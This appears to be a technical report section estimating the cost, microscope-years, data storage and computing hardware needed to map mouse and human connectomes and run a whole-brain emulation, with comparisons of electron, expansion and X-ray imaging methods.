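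- At FlyWire's rate per synapse, it would take up to about 130,000. Dorkenwald and colleagues put the density in mammalian cortex at less than one synapse per cubic micrometer, so 500 mm³ would hold at most 500 billion, about 3,850 times as many as the fly brain.
- At 40 hours per neuron, it would take 1.4 million.

The Wellcome figure is close to the one based on synapses, so it may describe a mouse map about as complete as FlyWire, in which more than half the synapses lack an identified neuron on at least one side. Correcting every neuron as thoroughly as the best ones in MICrONS could take over ten times as much work. Anyone who quotes a price for a mouse connectome should say which level of completeness they mean.

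Even 100,000 person-years of work, spread over 7 to 15 years, would take 7,000 to 14,000 people working full time (own calculation), more than the 5,000 or so who now work in brain emulation and all its neighboring fields. Wellcome concludes that the labor required must fall before anyone attempts the map. In 2024 it funded a group in Cambridge, England, to work toward a mouse connectome (Wellcome, *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology*, 2024).

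### Could it cost $100 million instead?

Schons now thinks a mouse map could be made in about five years for $100 million, roughly a hundredth of the Wellcome estimate. Payne also predicts five years and a 100-fold reduction in cost. The two forecasts are not independent, because Schons relies partly on E11's technology.

Payne's plan replaces electron microscopy with expansion microscopy, which davidad also proposed and which uses a gel to swell the tissue before imaging. He expects this to cut imaging costs to a tenth. More efficient software would make segmentation 10 to 100 times cheaper. Protein barcodes, which give neurons different color combinations, would remove most of the need for proofreading.

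On his figures, proofreading accounts for about 86% of today's cost at the bottom of the range (own calculation: $7 billion ÷ $8.1 billion). It accounts for more than 95%, as he says it does, only at the very top of the range and only if storage is excluded. Eliminating proofreading would still leave about $1.1 billion for imaging and segmentation, so the other savings are needed too.

If they do, imaging would cost about $30 million and segmentation $8 million to $80 million, for a total of $38 million to $110 million. At best, a $100 million budget would leave $62 million for proofreading, or 89 cents per neuron (own calculation). The budget also couldn't cover keeping the raw images, which would cost over $1 billion. Payne sensibly proposes compressing them as they come off the microscopes, but then nobody could go back to the originals if the software had missed something.

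If proofreading achieved only PATHFINDER's 80-fold saving, the Wellcome figure would fall to about $90 million to $260 million for proofreading and $130 million to $370 million for the whole map (own calculation). Later in the same essay, Schons puts the first mouse in the "low hundreds of millions" and each one after that in the tens of millions. The first-mouse figure seems better for planning, although it also assumes that proofreading becomes almost fully automatic.

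How much of this has anyone shown to work? Zanichelli and colleagues list three relevant results with expanded tissue:

- Researchers have traced neurons densely in small pieces of mouse cortex, at a resolution of about 20 nanometers.
- Other teams have imaged whole mouse brains far faster than electron microscopes could, but at lower resolution.
- Barcodes have helped software match up separated fragments of the same neuron in a proof of concept.

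Nobody has yet done all three together on a large volume. The pilot Payne presented in December 2024 covered part of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. Its 18 protein tags allow at most 262,144 combinations, far fewer than the mouse's 70 million neurons. To finish in five years, E11 planned to increase both the imaged volume and the number of barcodes about tenfold every year. At that rate, a project ending at 500 mm³ would start at around 0.005 mm³ and reach about 0.5 mm³ by December 2026 (own calculation).

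The start of the five years is also uncertain. Payne counts from December 2024, but Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* counts from when E11 completes its tools. If the second is right, a delay in the research delays the whole map.

The $100 million figure is therefore a research target rather than a price. A crash program could spend a few hundred million dollars trying to avoid the $9 billion to $23 billion cost of the Wellcome plan, and keep that plan as a fallback. Even if the attempt failed completely, the money wasted would be a small fraction of the total cost.

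### From $16,500 to one cent

Researchers often compare these projects by their cost per neuron. The first worm map cost $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, or about $5 million for the whole animal (own calculation), and took 15 years.

The $100 per neuron now quoted for small animals is an expert estimate. Zanichelli and colleagues give it for zebrafish larvae, whose maps were still being proofread when they wrote. According to Schons, one project to record and map a larva's brain had cost over $10 million since 2019. The brain has about 100,000 neurons, so that is already $100 per neuron before the map is complete (own calculation), though part of the money went on recording. For the fly, the figure seems about right. The Wellcome plan implies $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year of proofreading. At those rates, FlyWire's proofreading cost $17 to $50 per neuron (own calculation), which leaves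 a reasonable amount of the $100 for everything else.

The cost per neuron goes back up in rodents because their neurons are much bigger, not because the technology has gotten worse. Schons puts proofreading alone at about $1,000 per neuron, so proofreading a whole mouse brain would cost $70 billion, at least three times the top of the Wellcome range (own calculation). Neuron size also helps explain why the historical trend looks so steep, since its cheapest points come from animals with small neurons.

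Schons calculates that mapping a whole connectome for $1 billion would require a cost of about $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent per neuron for a human. At the past rate of a tenfold fall every 17 years, the 10,000-fold fall from $100 to one cent per neuron would take 68 years (own calculation), and longer from the higher rodent figure.

A crash program doesn't have to wait for the cost to fall to one cent per neuron, because it can spend more than $1 billion. With $100 billion for the map, it could spend $1.16 on each human neuron. That is still only about 1/860 of what it now costs to proofread a rodent neuron (own calculation), and the $1.16 would also have to cover imaging, computing and storage.

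## How many microscopes and years would it take to image a human brain?

Imaging a whole human brain with the best electron microscopes would take about 190,000 microscope-years. To finish in five years, a program would need about 38,000 microscopes, each costing $0.5 million to $10 million. Newer methods could in theory cut this to 10,000 to 20,000 microscope-years, but nobody has yet demonstrated one with both the speed and the resolution needed.

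### From a donated brain to thin slices

Technicians first have to preserve the brain. With laboratory animals, they pump fixative through the blood vessels as the animal dies, so it reaches the whole brain quickly. A human donor has to die first, and brain tissue starts to break down once the blood stops flowing, so a preservation team would have to be waiting nearby. The program would need to find out early, on many donated brains, how long preservation can be delayed before the finest wiring is damaged. The largest human sample imaged finely enough to trace neurons did not have this problem, because surgeons removed it from a living epilepsy patient. It was a piece of cortex of about 1 mm³, and a whole brain is 1.2 million times larger.

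Stains then have to soak in, mostly by diffusion, which takes time proportional to the square of the distance. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) reports that heavy-metal stains can now penetrate a whole mouse brain evenly. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, which makes it about 13.4 times larger in each direction, so the same stain would need about 180 times as long. Each week of soaking for a mouse brain would become almost three and a half years for a human one (own calculation).

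The program would therefore have to cut the brain before staining it. In a slab 1 mm thick, the stain has to travel only half a millimeter, and technicians can soak thousands of slabs at once. Zanichelli and colleagues say that labs routinely get good results with samples this thick, but that bigger brains are harder to cut into smooth 1 mm slices.

For electron microscopy, a machine with a diamond knife then cuts each slab into sections 30 to 40 nanometers thick and collects them on tape. Collins, Huffman and Koene estimate that 200 of these machines would need 11.4 years to section a human brain, so finishing in five years would take about 460 (own calculation). They assume sections 3 mm on a side, or about 3.3 billion sections in all (own calculation: 1.2 million mm³ ÷ 0.00036 mm³ per section). Their estimate is also a projection, because it combines the speed of one machine with the wider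 blade of another.

No one has stained, cut and imaged a whole human brain at the resolution needed to see synapses. Each of these steps works on small samples, and staining works on a whole mouse brain.

### Calculating scope-years

Microscopists divide a three-dimensional image into voxels, the equivalent of pixels in a flat one. The amount of imaging depends on how small the voxels are and how quickly a microscope records them:

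scope-years = brain volume ÷ (voxel volume × voxels per second × seconds per year)

The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into as many as 91 smaller beams, which scan neighboring patches of tissue at the same time. They can record 3.6 billion voxels per second in short bursts. Zanichelli and colleagues put the average at 100 million to 200 million once sample changes and downtime are included. Using the upper figure and voxels 10 nanometers on a side:

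1. A brain of 1,200 cm³ contains 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels.
2. At 200 million voxels per second, one microscope would need 6 × 10¹² seconds.
3. A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so the job takes about 190,000 scope-years.

At 100 million voxels per second, imaging a human brain would take 380,000 microscope-years. The Wellcome Trust's plan for a mouse brain calls for 100 microscope-years. Scaled up to a human brain, that is 240,000 (own calculation: 100 × 2,400), which is in the same range.

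The lower speed is closer to the one achieved with the human sample. A 61-beam microscope took 326 days to image it, at 4 × 4 × 33 nanometers per voxel. That is about 67 million voxels per second, or about 100 million for a 91-beam machine if speed rises in proportion to the number of beams (own calculation).

Voxel size matters even more than speed because halving the width of a voxel multiplies the number of voxels by eight. Specialists usually ask for voxels 10 to 20 nanometers wide. The job shrinks to about 56,000 scope-years with 15-nanometer voxels and 24,000 with 20-nanometer voxels (own calculation). But the thinnest axons, the fibers that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometers wide, so they would be only two or three voxels across at 20 nanometers. A crash program should test how coarse the images can be before it orders any microscopes, since the result could change the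 cost by tens of billions of dollars.

### What the electron microscopes would cost

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, each machine costs $0.5 million to $10 million, and maintaining it for three to five years costs about as much again. The table assumes that five years of maintenance costs the same as the machine and that the machines last as long as the campaign (own calculations).

| | Five-year campaign | Ten-year campaign |
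|---|---|---|
| Microscopes | 38,000 | 19,000 |
| Purchase | $19–380 billion | $9.5–190 billion |
| Maintenance | $19–380 billion | $19–380 billion |
| Total | $38–760 billion | $29–570 billion |

Taking ten years instead of five would halve the number of microscopes but save only a quarter of the money, because the total microscope-years of maintenance would be the same.

The low end of the price range is misleading for multibeam machines. The 61-beam model cost about $4 million, and 38,000 microscopes at that price would cost $152 billion before maintenance. But some cheaper electron microscopes are nearly as fast. Collins and colleagues describe four at Princeton, costing about $500,000 each, that steer the beam across nine patches of tissue before moving the stage. Together, the four should be able to image 1 mm³ in 37 days if they run 65% of the time. At that rate, a human brain would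 take about 490,000 scope-years, and a five-year campaign would need 97,000 microscopes costing $49 billion (own calculation). Collins and colleagues give a lower figure of 333,000 scope-years, which seems to leave out the downtime.

It would be hard to get 97,000 of them at that price, though. The Princeton machines are conversions of an older commercial microscope, and an earlier team that converted the same model bought its microscopes secondhand. A crash program would have to buy new ones, although a large order should lower the price of each.

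*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* includes another estimate for electron microscopes, from a slide by Logan Collins, a biomedical engineer at Washington University in St. Louis. The slide assumes 600,000 scope-years and $1 million per instrument, so 100,000 microscopes would take six years and cost $100 billion. This agrees reasonably well with the figures above and with the $100 billion that Schons suggests for a whole human connectome, but the microscopes alone would use up that amount, leaving no money for the rest of the mapping.

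Running costs could be far higher than any of these totals. Zanichelli and colleagues also report that advanced electron microscopes cost $1,000 to $5,000 per hour to use. At those rates, 190,000 scope-years would cost $1.7 trillion to $8.3 trillion (own calculation: 1.67 billion hours). The quoted rates probably include staff, buildings and a lot of idle time, because even a $10 million microscope with $10 million of maintenance would cost only about $460 per hour over five years of constant use. A factory that ran its microscopes day and night should have a much lower hourly cost, though it would still have to pay staff, and nobody has run such a factory yet.

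### Swelling the brain instead

Expansion microscopy would replace electron microscopes with cheaper light microscopes. The best demonstration so far is LICONN (light-microscopy-based connectomics), which Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues described in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (2025). They embedded thin slices of mouse brain in a series of gels, swelled the tissue about 16-fold in each direction and stained all the proteins. They then imaged it with a standard confocal microscope that scanned about 300 points at once.

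The images were sharp enough to trace axons. Two people followed 37 stretches of axon without seeing the fluorescent label that marked the right path, and they made only one mistake. But the stretches totaled less than a millimeter, and many human axons are centimeters long.

LICONN took 6.5 hours to image about 0.001 mm³ of tissue, a rate of 17 million voxels per second. At that rate, with voxels of about 10 × 10 × 25 nanometers, one microscope would take about 900,000 years to image a human brain (own calculation: 4.8 × 10²⁰ voxels ÷ 17 million per second). Finishing in five years would require about 180,000 microscopes.

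The microscope causes this delay, not the gel, so a faster microscope might solve the problem. The obvious candidate is ExA-SPIM, which Glaser, Chandrashekar and colleagues built to image whole expanded mouse brains (*Expansion-assisted selective plane illumination microscopy for nanoscale imaging of centimeter-scale tissues*, 2025). It records up to 946 million voxels per second, about 56 times as many as LICONN. At that rate, the 900,000 scope-years would fall to about 16,000, and a five-year campaign would need only about 3,200 microscopes.

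Unfortunately, ExA-SPIM's images are much blurrier, with a resolution of about 1.5 micrometers side to side and 3 micrometers in depth, compared with about 0.28 and 0.73 for the LICONN microscope. To match LICONN's 20-nanometer resolution, ExA-SPIM would need tissue expanded 75-fold in each direction (own calculation: 1,500 ÷ 20). Routine methods expand tissue 4- to 16-fold, and the most extreme ones reach 40-fold or a little more. Collins and colleagues left ExA-SPIM out of their comparison because even 24-fold expansion would probably be too little.

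The alternative is a new lens about five times sharper that still fills a 151-megapixel camera. Glaser and colleagues say the trade-off between sharpness and field of view comes from the limits of lens design and manufacturing, not from a law of physics. Such a lens may therefore be possible, but 16,000 scope-years is only a target until somebody builds one. The light might also be too dim. Swelling tissue 16-fold in each dimension spreads the same dye through 4,096 times the volume, which can require longer exposures, although denser stains may make up for this.

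Another microscope that gets closer to the goal images the top layer of a gel, dissolves it with ultraviolet light, then images the next, so it can use a sharp lens that only works at close range. Its developers imaged a mouse's olfactory bulb in 10 days after 2-fold expansion. They could follow axons, but not all of the synapses or dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's input. Collins and colleagues calculate that with 4.5-fold expansion it could image a human brain in about 11,400 scope-years, at $300,000 per microscope.

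This estimate is a best case because it assumes that small voxels guarantee sharp images. Ordinary light microscopes can at best separate details 200 to 300 nanometers apart, so 4.5-fold expansion would give a resolution of 44 to 67 nanometers, two or three times worse than LICONN (own calculation). Expanding the tissue 10-fold would improve the resolution to 20 to 30 nanometers, but the volume to image would be 11 times larger, so imaging it at the same speed would take about 125,000 scope-years (own calculation).

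A slow microscope could also be good value if it were cheap enough. Collins and colleagues include a light-sheet design that costs $104,000. With 24-fold expansion, it would need about 300,000 scope-years to image a human brain (own calculation from the microscope's stated speed; their table gives 373,000). Finishing in five years would take about 60,000 microscopes, costing about $6 billion. Nobody has tried this design with 24-fold expansion either.

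### Five cubic meters of gel

A human brain expanded 16-fold in each direction would fill about 4.9 m³ and be about 2.7 meters long (own calculation: 0.0012 m³ × 4,096, and 167 mm × 16). Almost all of it would be water and gel. The program would have to cut it up because no microscope could hold it whole.

Most expansion methods work on tissue no more than 0.1 mm thick. Glaser and colleagues expanded whole mouse brains, but only 3- to 4-fold, and they first had to remove the fats that make nerve fibers cloudy. Cut into slices 0.05 mm thick, a human brain would cover 24 m², which would expand to about 6,100 m², a little less than a soccer field (own calculation).

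Collins and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no proper way to cut tissue for expansion microscopy, either before or after expanding it. The materials that normally hold tissue steady under the knife can stop it from swelling later, and swollen gel is too elastic to cut cleanly. A laser might work better, because after expansion the beam would destroy less of the original tissue. Expansion would need far fewer cuts than electron microscopy, so cutting should not be a large expense once someone finds a good method.

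Labeling proteins adds imaging time. Technicians can wash out one set of labels, apply another and image the tissue again, but each additional round at full resolution takes as long as the first. If the program had to image 24 proteins and could label four at a time, it would need six rounds. That would raise the hoped-for 16,000 scope-years to 96,000, and LICONN's 900,000 to 5.4 million (own calculation).

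Tavakoli and colleagues trained a neural network to predict where certain synaptic proteins are from the general protein stain alone. If similar predictions also worked for the proteins that control how neurons behave, as davidad's X-ray plan requires, most of the brain would need only one round of imaging.

### X-rays

Synchrotron X-rays pass through thick tissue, so the brain needs much less cutting. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of about ten synchrotron facilities in Asia and the Pacific, wants to use them to image a whole human brain. *Imaging with Coherent X-rays* (Margaritondo and Hwu, 2021) said the collaboration aimed to do so in a few years. SYNAPSE's voxels are 0.3 micrometers on a side, 30 times as wide as those in the electron microscope calculation. They are small enough to show cell bodies and long-distance connections, but not synapses.

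Zanichelli and colleagues report imaging 1 mm³ per minute at this resolution. At that speed, one X-ray station would cover a human brain in 2.3 years, and ten would take 12 weeks (own calculation). The tissue usually survives the X-rays, so a crash program could X-ray each slab before cutting it further and use the coarse images to help fit the fine ones together.

Researchers have already tried parts of this. *Synchrotron radiation-based tomography of an entire mouse brain with sub-micron voxels* (2024) covers a whole mouse brain. *Near‐Freezing‐Temperature Golgi Neuronal Staining for X‐ray Imaging of Human Brain* describes imaging blocks of human brain tissue up to 2.3 mm thick at a Taiwanese synchrotron, using a stain that marks only a small share of the neurons. An April 2026 preprint by Chourrout, Gong and colleagues, *Hierarchical X-ray microscopy and mesoscopic diffusion MRI in the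 same brain*, combines X-ray images of a human brain with MRI scans of its fiber pathways.

To make synapses visible, Collins has proposed swelling the brain before X-raying it. In an early version of the idea, reproduced in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Feasibility of mapping the human brain with expansion x-ray microscopy*, he suggested that this could image a whole human brain in about a year for roughly $10 million, with voxels under 100 nanometers. In a later LessWrong comment, he still aimed for one year, but with 11-fold expansion and 27-nanometer voxels.

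Current speeds are far too slow for either version. At 1 mm³ per minute, one X-ray station would take about 62 years with 100-nanometer voxels and about 3,000 years with 27-nanometer voxels (own calculations: 1.2 million mm³ × 27 and × 1,331). Even if SYNAPSE reaches its next-phase goal of 0.2 mm³ per second, the 27-nanometer version would take about 250 station-years. Collins, Huffman and Koene themselves set a limit of 18 nanometers for cubic voxels, which would take about 10,600 station-years at 1 mm³ per minute. At davidad's price of $10 million per station, that would cost about $21 billion for a five-year campaign or $11 billion for a ten-year one (own calculation).

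So X-rays might still be cheaper than electron microscopes, if they can image expanded tissue at all. In the first test, described in *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy*, Collins (2026) used a $20,000 grant to have a piece of mouse cortex expanded, stained with gold and scanned with a laboratory X-ray machine. Cell bodies were visible, mainly because the gold had stained everything around them more strongly, but axons and dendrites were not. The gold soaked in only a few hundred micrometers, and the sample shrank from 18 times its original width to 8 times.

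A synchrotron's beam is much stronger and would destroy the gel, so Collins expects the tissue will have to be frozen. Gold absorbs X-rays, so it could make the heating worse. He also puts the top speed of current synchrotrons lower, at 0.5 mm³ per minute, which would double all the station-years above.

X-ray imaging may make expansion unnecessary. DI Europe's *X-Rays Enable High-Resolution 3D Brain Mapping at PSI* describes X-ray images that a Swiss institute made without swelling the tissue, and that match good electron microscopy. Each scan took days and covered only a small sample. The institute has since upgraded its synchrotron to deliver up to 100 times as much usable X-ray light, which could in principle make the scans up to 100 times faster.

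### What a factory can and can't fix

The table compares the main options by purchase cost alone (own calculations). The two expansion rows assume $300,000 per microscope.

| Method | Scope-years | Five-year campaign | Ten-year campaign | What researchers have shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multibeam electron microscopes | 190,000 | 38,000 machines, $19–380 billion | 19,000 machines, $9.5–190 billion | 1 mm³ of human cortex, at lower speed |
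| LICONN as demonstrated | 900,000 | 180,000 machines, $54 billion | 90,000 machines, $27 billion | 0.001 mm³ of mouse cortex |
| LICONN at ExA-SPIM's speed | 16,000 | 3,200 machines, $1 billion | 1,600 machines, $0.5 billion | Speed and sharpness separately |
| X-rays of expanded tissue | 10,600 | 2,100 stations, $21 billion | 1,060 stations, $11 billion | Cell bodies only |

Fast expansion microscopy would be so much cheaper that it makes sense to spend a billion dollars or more on research into lenses, gels and cutting methods before ordering tens of thousands of electron microscopes. If the research took three years and worked, the program would probably still finish sooner, since it would need less than a tenth as many machines.

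Parts are easier to get for ExA-SPIM microscopes than for multibeam electron microscopes. Glaser and colleagues built ExA-SPIM around a lens and camera that manufacturers already produce in quantity for inspecting electronics. Multibeam electron microscopes are specialized and scarce, so their makers would have to build new factories and train new suppliers to make many more of them.

Building the microscopes also takes up part of the schedule. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Sandberg suggests starting with 6 microscopes and then going to 60, 600 and 6,000, testing the whole process at each stage. If suppliers delivered the electron microscopes at a steady rate over the first four years, the average machine would work for eight years of a ten-year campaign, and the program would need about 24,000 machines instead of 19,000. In a five-year campaign, the average machine would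 work for only three years, and the program would need 63,000 instead of 38,000 (own calculation). A five-year campaign is therefore much less realistic than it appears from simple division, unless the factories start production well before imaging begins.

Mass production should also reduce mistakes, because technicians and robots would repeat the same steps millions of times. But even a very low failure rate would do a lot of damage. If the program ruined one block of tissue in a thousand, it would lose about 86 million neurons, more than there are in a whole mouse brain (own calculation). If it lost one ultrathin section in 10,000, an axon running 10 centimeters across the sections would have about 250 gaps (own calculation: 2.5 million sections of 40 nanometers). Software can often bridge a single missing section, but several in a row are much harder to bridge.

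The program could practice on any number of donated brains and start the final scan only when losses were low enough. For a generic emulation, it could also fill some of the remaining gaps with typical wiring from other brains, but this wouldn't work for an emulation of a specific person.

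## How much storage and computing would be needed?

A scan of a human brain with 10-nanometer voxels would produce about 2.4 zettabytes of images (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). The hard drives to hold them would cost about $46 billion, but compression could bring that below $1 billion. Running the finished model would probably cost a few hundred million dollars a year. The largest expense could be the computers that trace neurons through the images, which could cost anywhere from $19 billion to $1.9 trillion.

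### The size of the scan

A human brain contains 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels of this size, and Zanichelli and colleagues allow two bytes for each, which gives the 2.4 zettabytes.

The most direct check on the figure of two bytes per voxel is H01, the data set from the surgical sample of human cortex, described by Shapson-Coe and colleagues in a 2024 paper. H01 covers 1.05 mm³ and takes up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would fill 1.6 zettabytes. But H01's voxels are about half the volume of 10-nanometer voxels, so it uses only 0.7 bytes per voxel. A 10-nanometer scan of a whole brain stored the same way would need about 0.84 zettabytes (own calculations). Two bytes per voxel is therefore a high estimate for plain gray images, perhaps by a factor of three.

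Other figures are closer to 2.4 zettabytes. *On human nanoscale synaptome* reports that a cubic millimeter of mouse cortex produced more than 2 petabytes, which scales to more than 2.4 zettabytes for a whole human brain (own calculation: 2 petabytes × 1.2 million). *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* cites an older estimate of 2 million petabytes, or 2 zettabytes.

With coarser voxels, 25 nanometers wide, the scan would shrink to about 150 exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes), but the thinnest axons would be only two voxels wide. Imaging in color would enlarge the scan, because each fluorescent label adds another full set of images. Zanichelli and colleagues consider 30-color scans, which would fill 72 zettabytes with 10-nanometer voxels.

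They also cite a 2024 compression method that makes the images 128 times smaller without harming the tracing. *Towards 1000-fold Electron Microscopy Image Compression for Connectomics via VQ-VAE* (2025) reaches 1,024-fold compression with a neural network that replaces patches of the image with short codes and later redraws the picture from them. Software could still outline cells in single sections at that level. Following a thin axon through thousands of sections is a harder test, and a network that redraws images might add convincing details that were never in the tissue. A crash program could reasonably plan on 128-fold compression, but not yet on 1,024-fold.

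### Buying the drives

The drive maker Seagate had revenue of $4.23 billion in the quarter that ended on October 2, 2026 (24/7 Wall St., *Seagate Tops Q1 2027 Estimates but Guides to $4.8B Next Quarter*, 2026). It shipped 220 exabytes of storage that quarter, according to a Chinese report on its earnings call (鲍, *希捷电话会*, 2026). Dividing revenue by capacity gives about $19 per terabyte (own calculation). The table uses this price for a single copy of the scan (own calculations).

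| Scan | Uncompressed | Drives | Compressed 128-fold | Drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nm, gray | 2.4 zettabytes | $46 billion | 19 exabytes | $360 million |
| 10 nm, 30 colors | 72 zettabytes | $1.4 trillion | 560 exabytes | $11 billion |
| 25 nm, gray | 150 exabytes | $3 billion | 1.2 exabytes | $23 million |
| 25 nm, 30 colors | 4.6 zettabytes | $89 billion | 36 exabytes | $690 million |

Storage has recently become more expensive. A year earlier, Seagate shipped 182 exabytes on revenue of about $2.6 billion, according to Finviz's *Seagate's Q1 Earnings & Sales Top, Product Uptake & Pricing Lift Margins*. That was about $14 per terabyte, so the price has since risen by a third (own calculation).

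Supply could be a bigger obstacle than price. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a forecast that the world's digital storage would total 16 zettabytes in 2025. An uncompressed gray scan would take up 15% of that, and a 30-color scan would need four and a half times the total. Seagate has already committed most of its high-capacity production through 2028. Western Digital had revenue of $4.38 billion in the same quarter and also reported firmer prices, according to EconoTimes' *Western Digital Posts 55% Fiscal First-Quarter Revenue Growth* (2026). If it charged about the same per terabyte as Seagate, the two companies together shipped around 450 exabytes that quarter, and the uncompressed gray scan would use up 16 months of their combined output. The compressed version would need eight days of Seagate's output (own calculations).

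During a five-year scan, the program could also hold each original image for only three months, long enough to trace the neurons and check the result, and then keep just the compressed version. The originals would then need about 120 exabytes of reusable space, or $2.3 billion of drives (own calculation: 2.4 zettabytes ÷ 20). Zanichelli and colleagues want early projects to keep enough raw data to show the smallest structures, since nobody knows yet which of them matter. Saving the originals from a few percent of the brain might be a sensible compromise.

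Magnetic tape could also store the originals. It is slow to search but suits copies that people rarely open. At an assumed $5 per terabyte, tape for the whole gray scan would cost $12 billion (own calculation).

The cost of storage includes servers, buildings and electricity as well as the drives, and backups would multiply the space needed by two or three. The Wellcome plan for a mouse brain put the cost of storing 500 petabytes at over $1 billion, or $2,000 per terabyte, about 100 times the price of the drives. This may cover years of commercial cloud storage. At a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month, $1 billion would pay for a little over eight years (own calculation). At the Wellcome rate, storing even the compressed gray scan would cost about $38 billion, so the program should own its storage.

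### Moving the data

Imaging the brain in one year would produce about 600 terabits of data per second, or 5 after compression. Using 30 colors would raise this to 18,000 terabits per second, or 140 after compression. For comparison, Zanichelli and colleagues report that the detectors at CERN's particle collider generate about 8,000 terabits per second, which filtering reduces to 400. Google has shown that the network inside one of its data centers can carry 13,000 terabits per second.

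CERN is only a partial precedent, because physicists can throw away uninteresting collisions, while a brain scan has to keep some record of all the tissue. But dividing the scan among many microscopes makes the data easier to handle. An electron microscope that records 200 million voxels per second produces 3.2 gigabits per second (own calculation), which fits on an ordinary 10-gigabit network link. If each microscope has a computer beside it to compress the images, moving them shouldn't delay the program.

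### Tracing the neurons

Computers have to align the images and trace the neurons before anyone can correct the map. Processing H01 alone took thousands of Google's AI chips, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The Wellcome plan budgets $800 million for this work on a mouse brain. If the cost rises in proportion to volume, the same methods would cost $1.9 trillion for a human brain (own calculation: $800 million × 2,400), far more than the microscopes would cost in most of the scenarios above.

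E11 Bio hopes to make segmentation 10 to 100 times cheaper, which would reduce the cost for a human brain to between $19 billion and $190 billion. If all the money went to renting Nvidia H100 chips at $2 per hour for five years, it would cover about 220,000 chips in the cheapest case and 22 million in the Wellcome case (own calculations). Zanichelli and colleagues describe Colossus, a data center built by Elon Musk's xAI, as having 100,000 H100s, with plans to double that. The largest AI data centers of late 2026 are even larger. The program could therefore rent enough computing for the cheapest case, but at the Wellcome price, tracing would become one of its slowest and most expensive parts.

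Large savings are probably possible. At current rental prices, the Wellcome figure would buy nearly 3 billion low-precision operations for each voxel (own calculation: 1.6 billionths of a dollar per voxel, at 10¹⁵ operations per second). People could keep looking for these savings under the baseline reading of frozen AI, but under the stricter reading the program could use only the tracing networks that existed in December 2026.

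### What it takes to run the model

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the hardware for two kinds of model. The simple one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Each has a single changing quantity, its voltage V, which incoming current pushes up and which leaks back toward a resting level E:

C × dV/dt = −g × (V − E) + I

Here C is the neuron's capacity to hold charge, g is how fast it leaks and I is the incoming current. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. Simulating a neuron this way takes roughly 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond.

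The moderately complex model divides each neuron into five compartments and calculates how ion channels open and close in each one. Its synapses weaken or strengthen briefly with use but have no lasting plasticity. Even so, the model's hardware needs are a reasonable basis for a budget.

The emulation would need more chips for memory than for arithmetic. Simulating the five-compartment neurons would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, or some 6,400 H100s working at full speed (own calculation, at 1,000 operations per compartment per millisecond). Storing four 32-bit numbers for each of 170 trillion synapses would take 2.7 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding the model would take 34,000 chips (own calculation). Schons estimates 1 to 3 petabytes, which implies roughly 10,000 to 40,000 chips.

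Reading that memory fast enough can take far more chips than storing it. A typical simulation updates everything every tenth of a millisecond. Reading 2.7 petabytes 10,000 times a second would take about 9 million H100s, since each can read only about 3 terabytes per second (own calculation). Updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it avoids most of this reading. If neurons fire once a second on average, it cuts the reading 10,000-fold, and 34,000 chips are enough again. But few brain-modeling programs support this on large groups of chips, and it helps less when many neurons fire at once.

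According to Zanichelli and colleagues, every two years the peak arithmetic speed of chips has tripled, while the speed of reading memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Waiting for faster chips would therefore help less than the growth in arithmetic speed suggests.

Renting 10,000 to 40,000 H100s at $2 per hour each would cost $175 million to $700 million per year (own calculation). This would pay only for running one emulation. Finding the right settings for the neurons would take many more runs, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no reliable way to estimate how many.

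### The Fudan simulation

The simulation at Fudan University is the closest anyone has come to running a model this large. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers built the model from MRI scans of one of the authors. They divided his brain into about 24,000 blocks and gave each block neurons in proportion to its gray matter. They used a type of MRI that follows water along nerve fibers to estimate how likely neurons in one block are to connect to neurons in another. The individual connections were guesses drawn from these probabilities.

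The full model had 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, or about 560 per neuron. It ran on 14,012 GPUs with 16 gigabytes of memory each. About 2,800 H100s would have the same total memory (own calculation). The model took 65 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity when neurons fired about 7 times per second, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times per second. At the slower speed, simulating a day would take four months.

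*Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) attributes the slowness to reading memory and communication between chips, not to arithmetic. The problem is worse with real wiring than with evenly spread wiring, because some parts of the brain have many more connections than others. The group cut the heaviest traffic by about half by choosing more carefully which neurons to put on the same chip.

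They tuned a smaller version, with 200 million neurons, to match the author's brain scans, and used the results to set up the full model. The match was good at rest, with an average correlation of 0.93. In a test where the author rated pictures, they set the activity of the model's visual input area from his scan and let the rest of the model respond. The average correlation across the brain was 0.53. But each point in such a scan averages over a huge number of neurons, so a model can match the scan even if its wiring is wrong. The simulation also left out learning and the delays as signals travel between neurons. It provides good evidence that a computer can hold a model of this size, but very little evidence about whether the model would think.

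### If the model needs more detail

The number of synapses is the most obvious uncertainty. If the brain has 520 trillion instead of 170 trillion, the moderately complex model would need 104,000 H100s just for memory. Modeling lasting plasticity would mean storing more numbers for every synapse, and if that doubled the storage, the total would rise to about 208,000 H100s (own calculations). A large AI data center could still run such an emulation, but each one would occupy most or all of the center.

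More detailed neurons would make arithmetic the main limit again. With 500 compartments per neuron instead of five, the neurons alone would need about 640,000 H100s to run in real time (own calculation), or 64,000 at a tenth of that speed. The slower emulation would be fine for most tests, but not for doing years of research.

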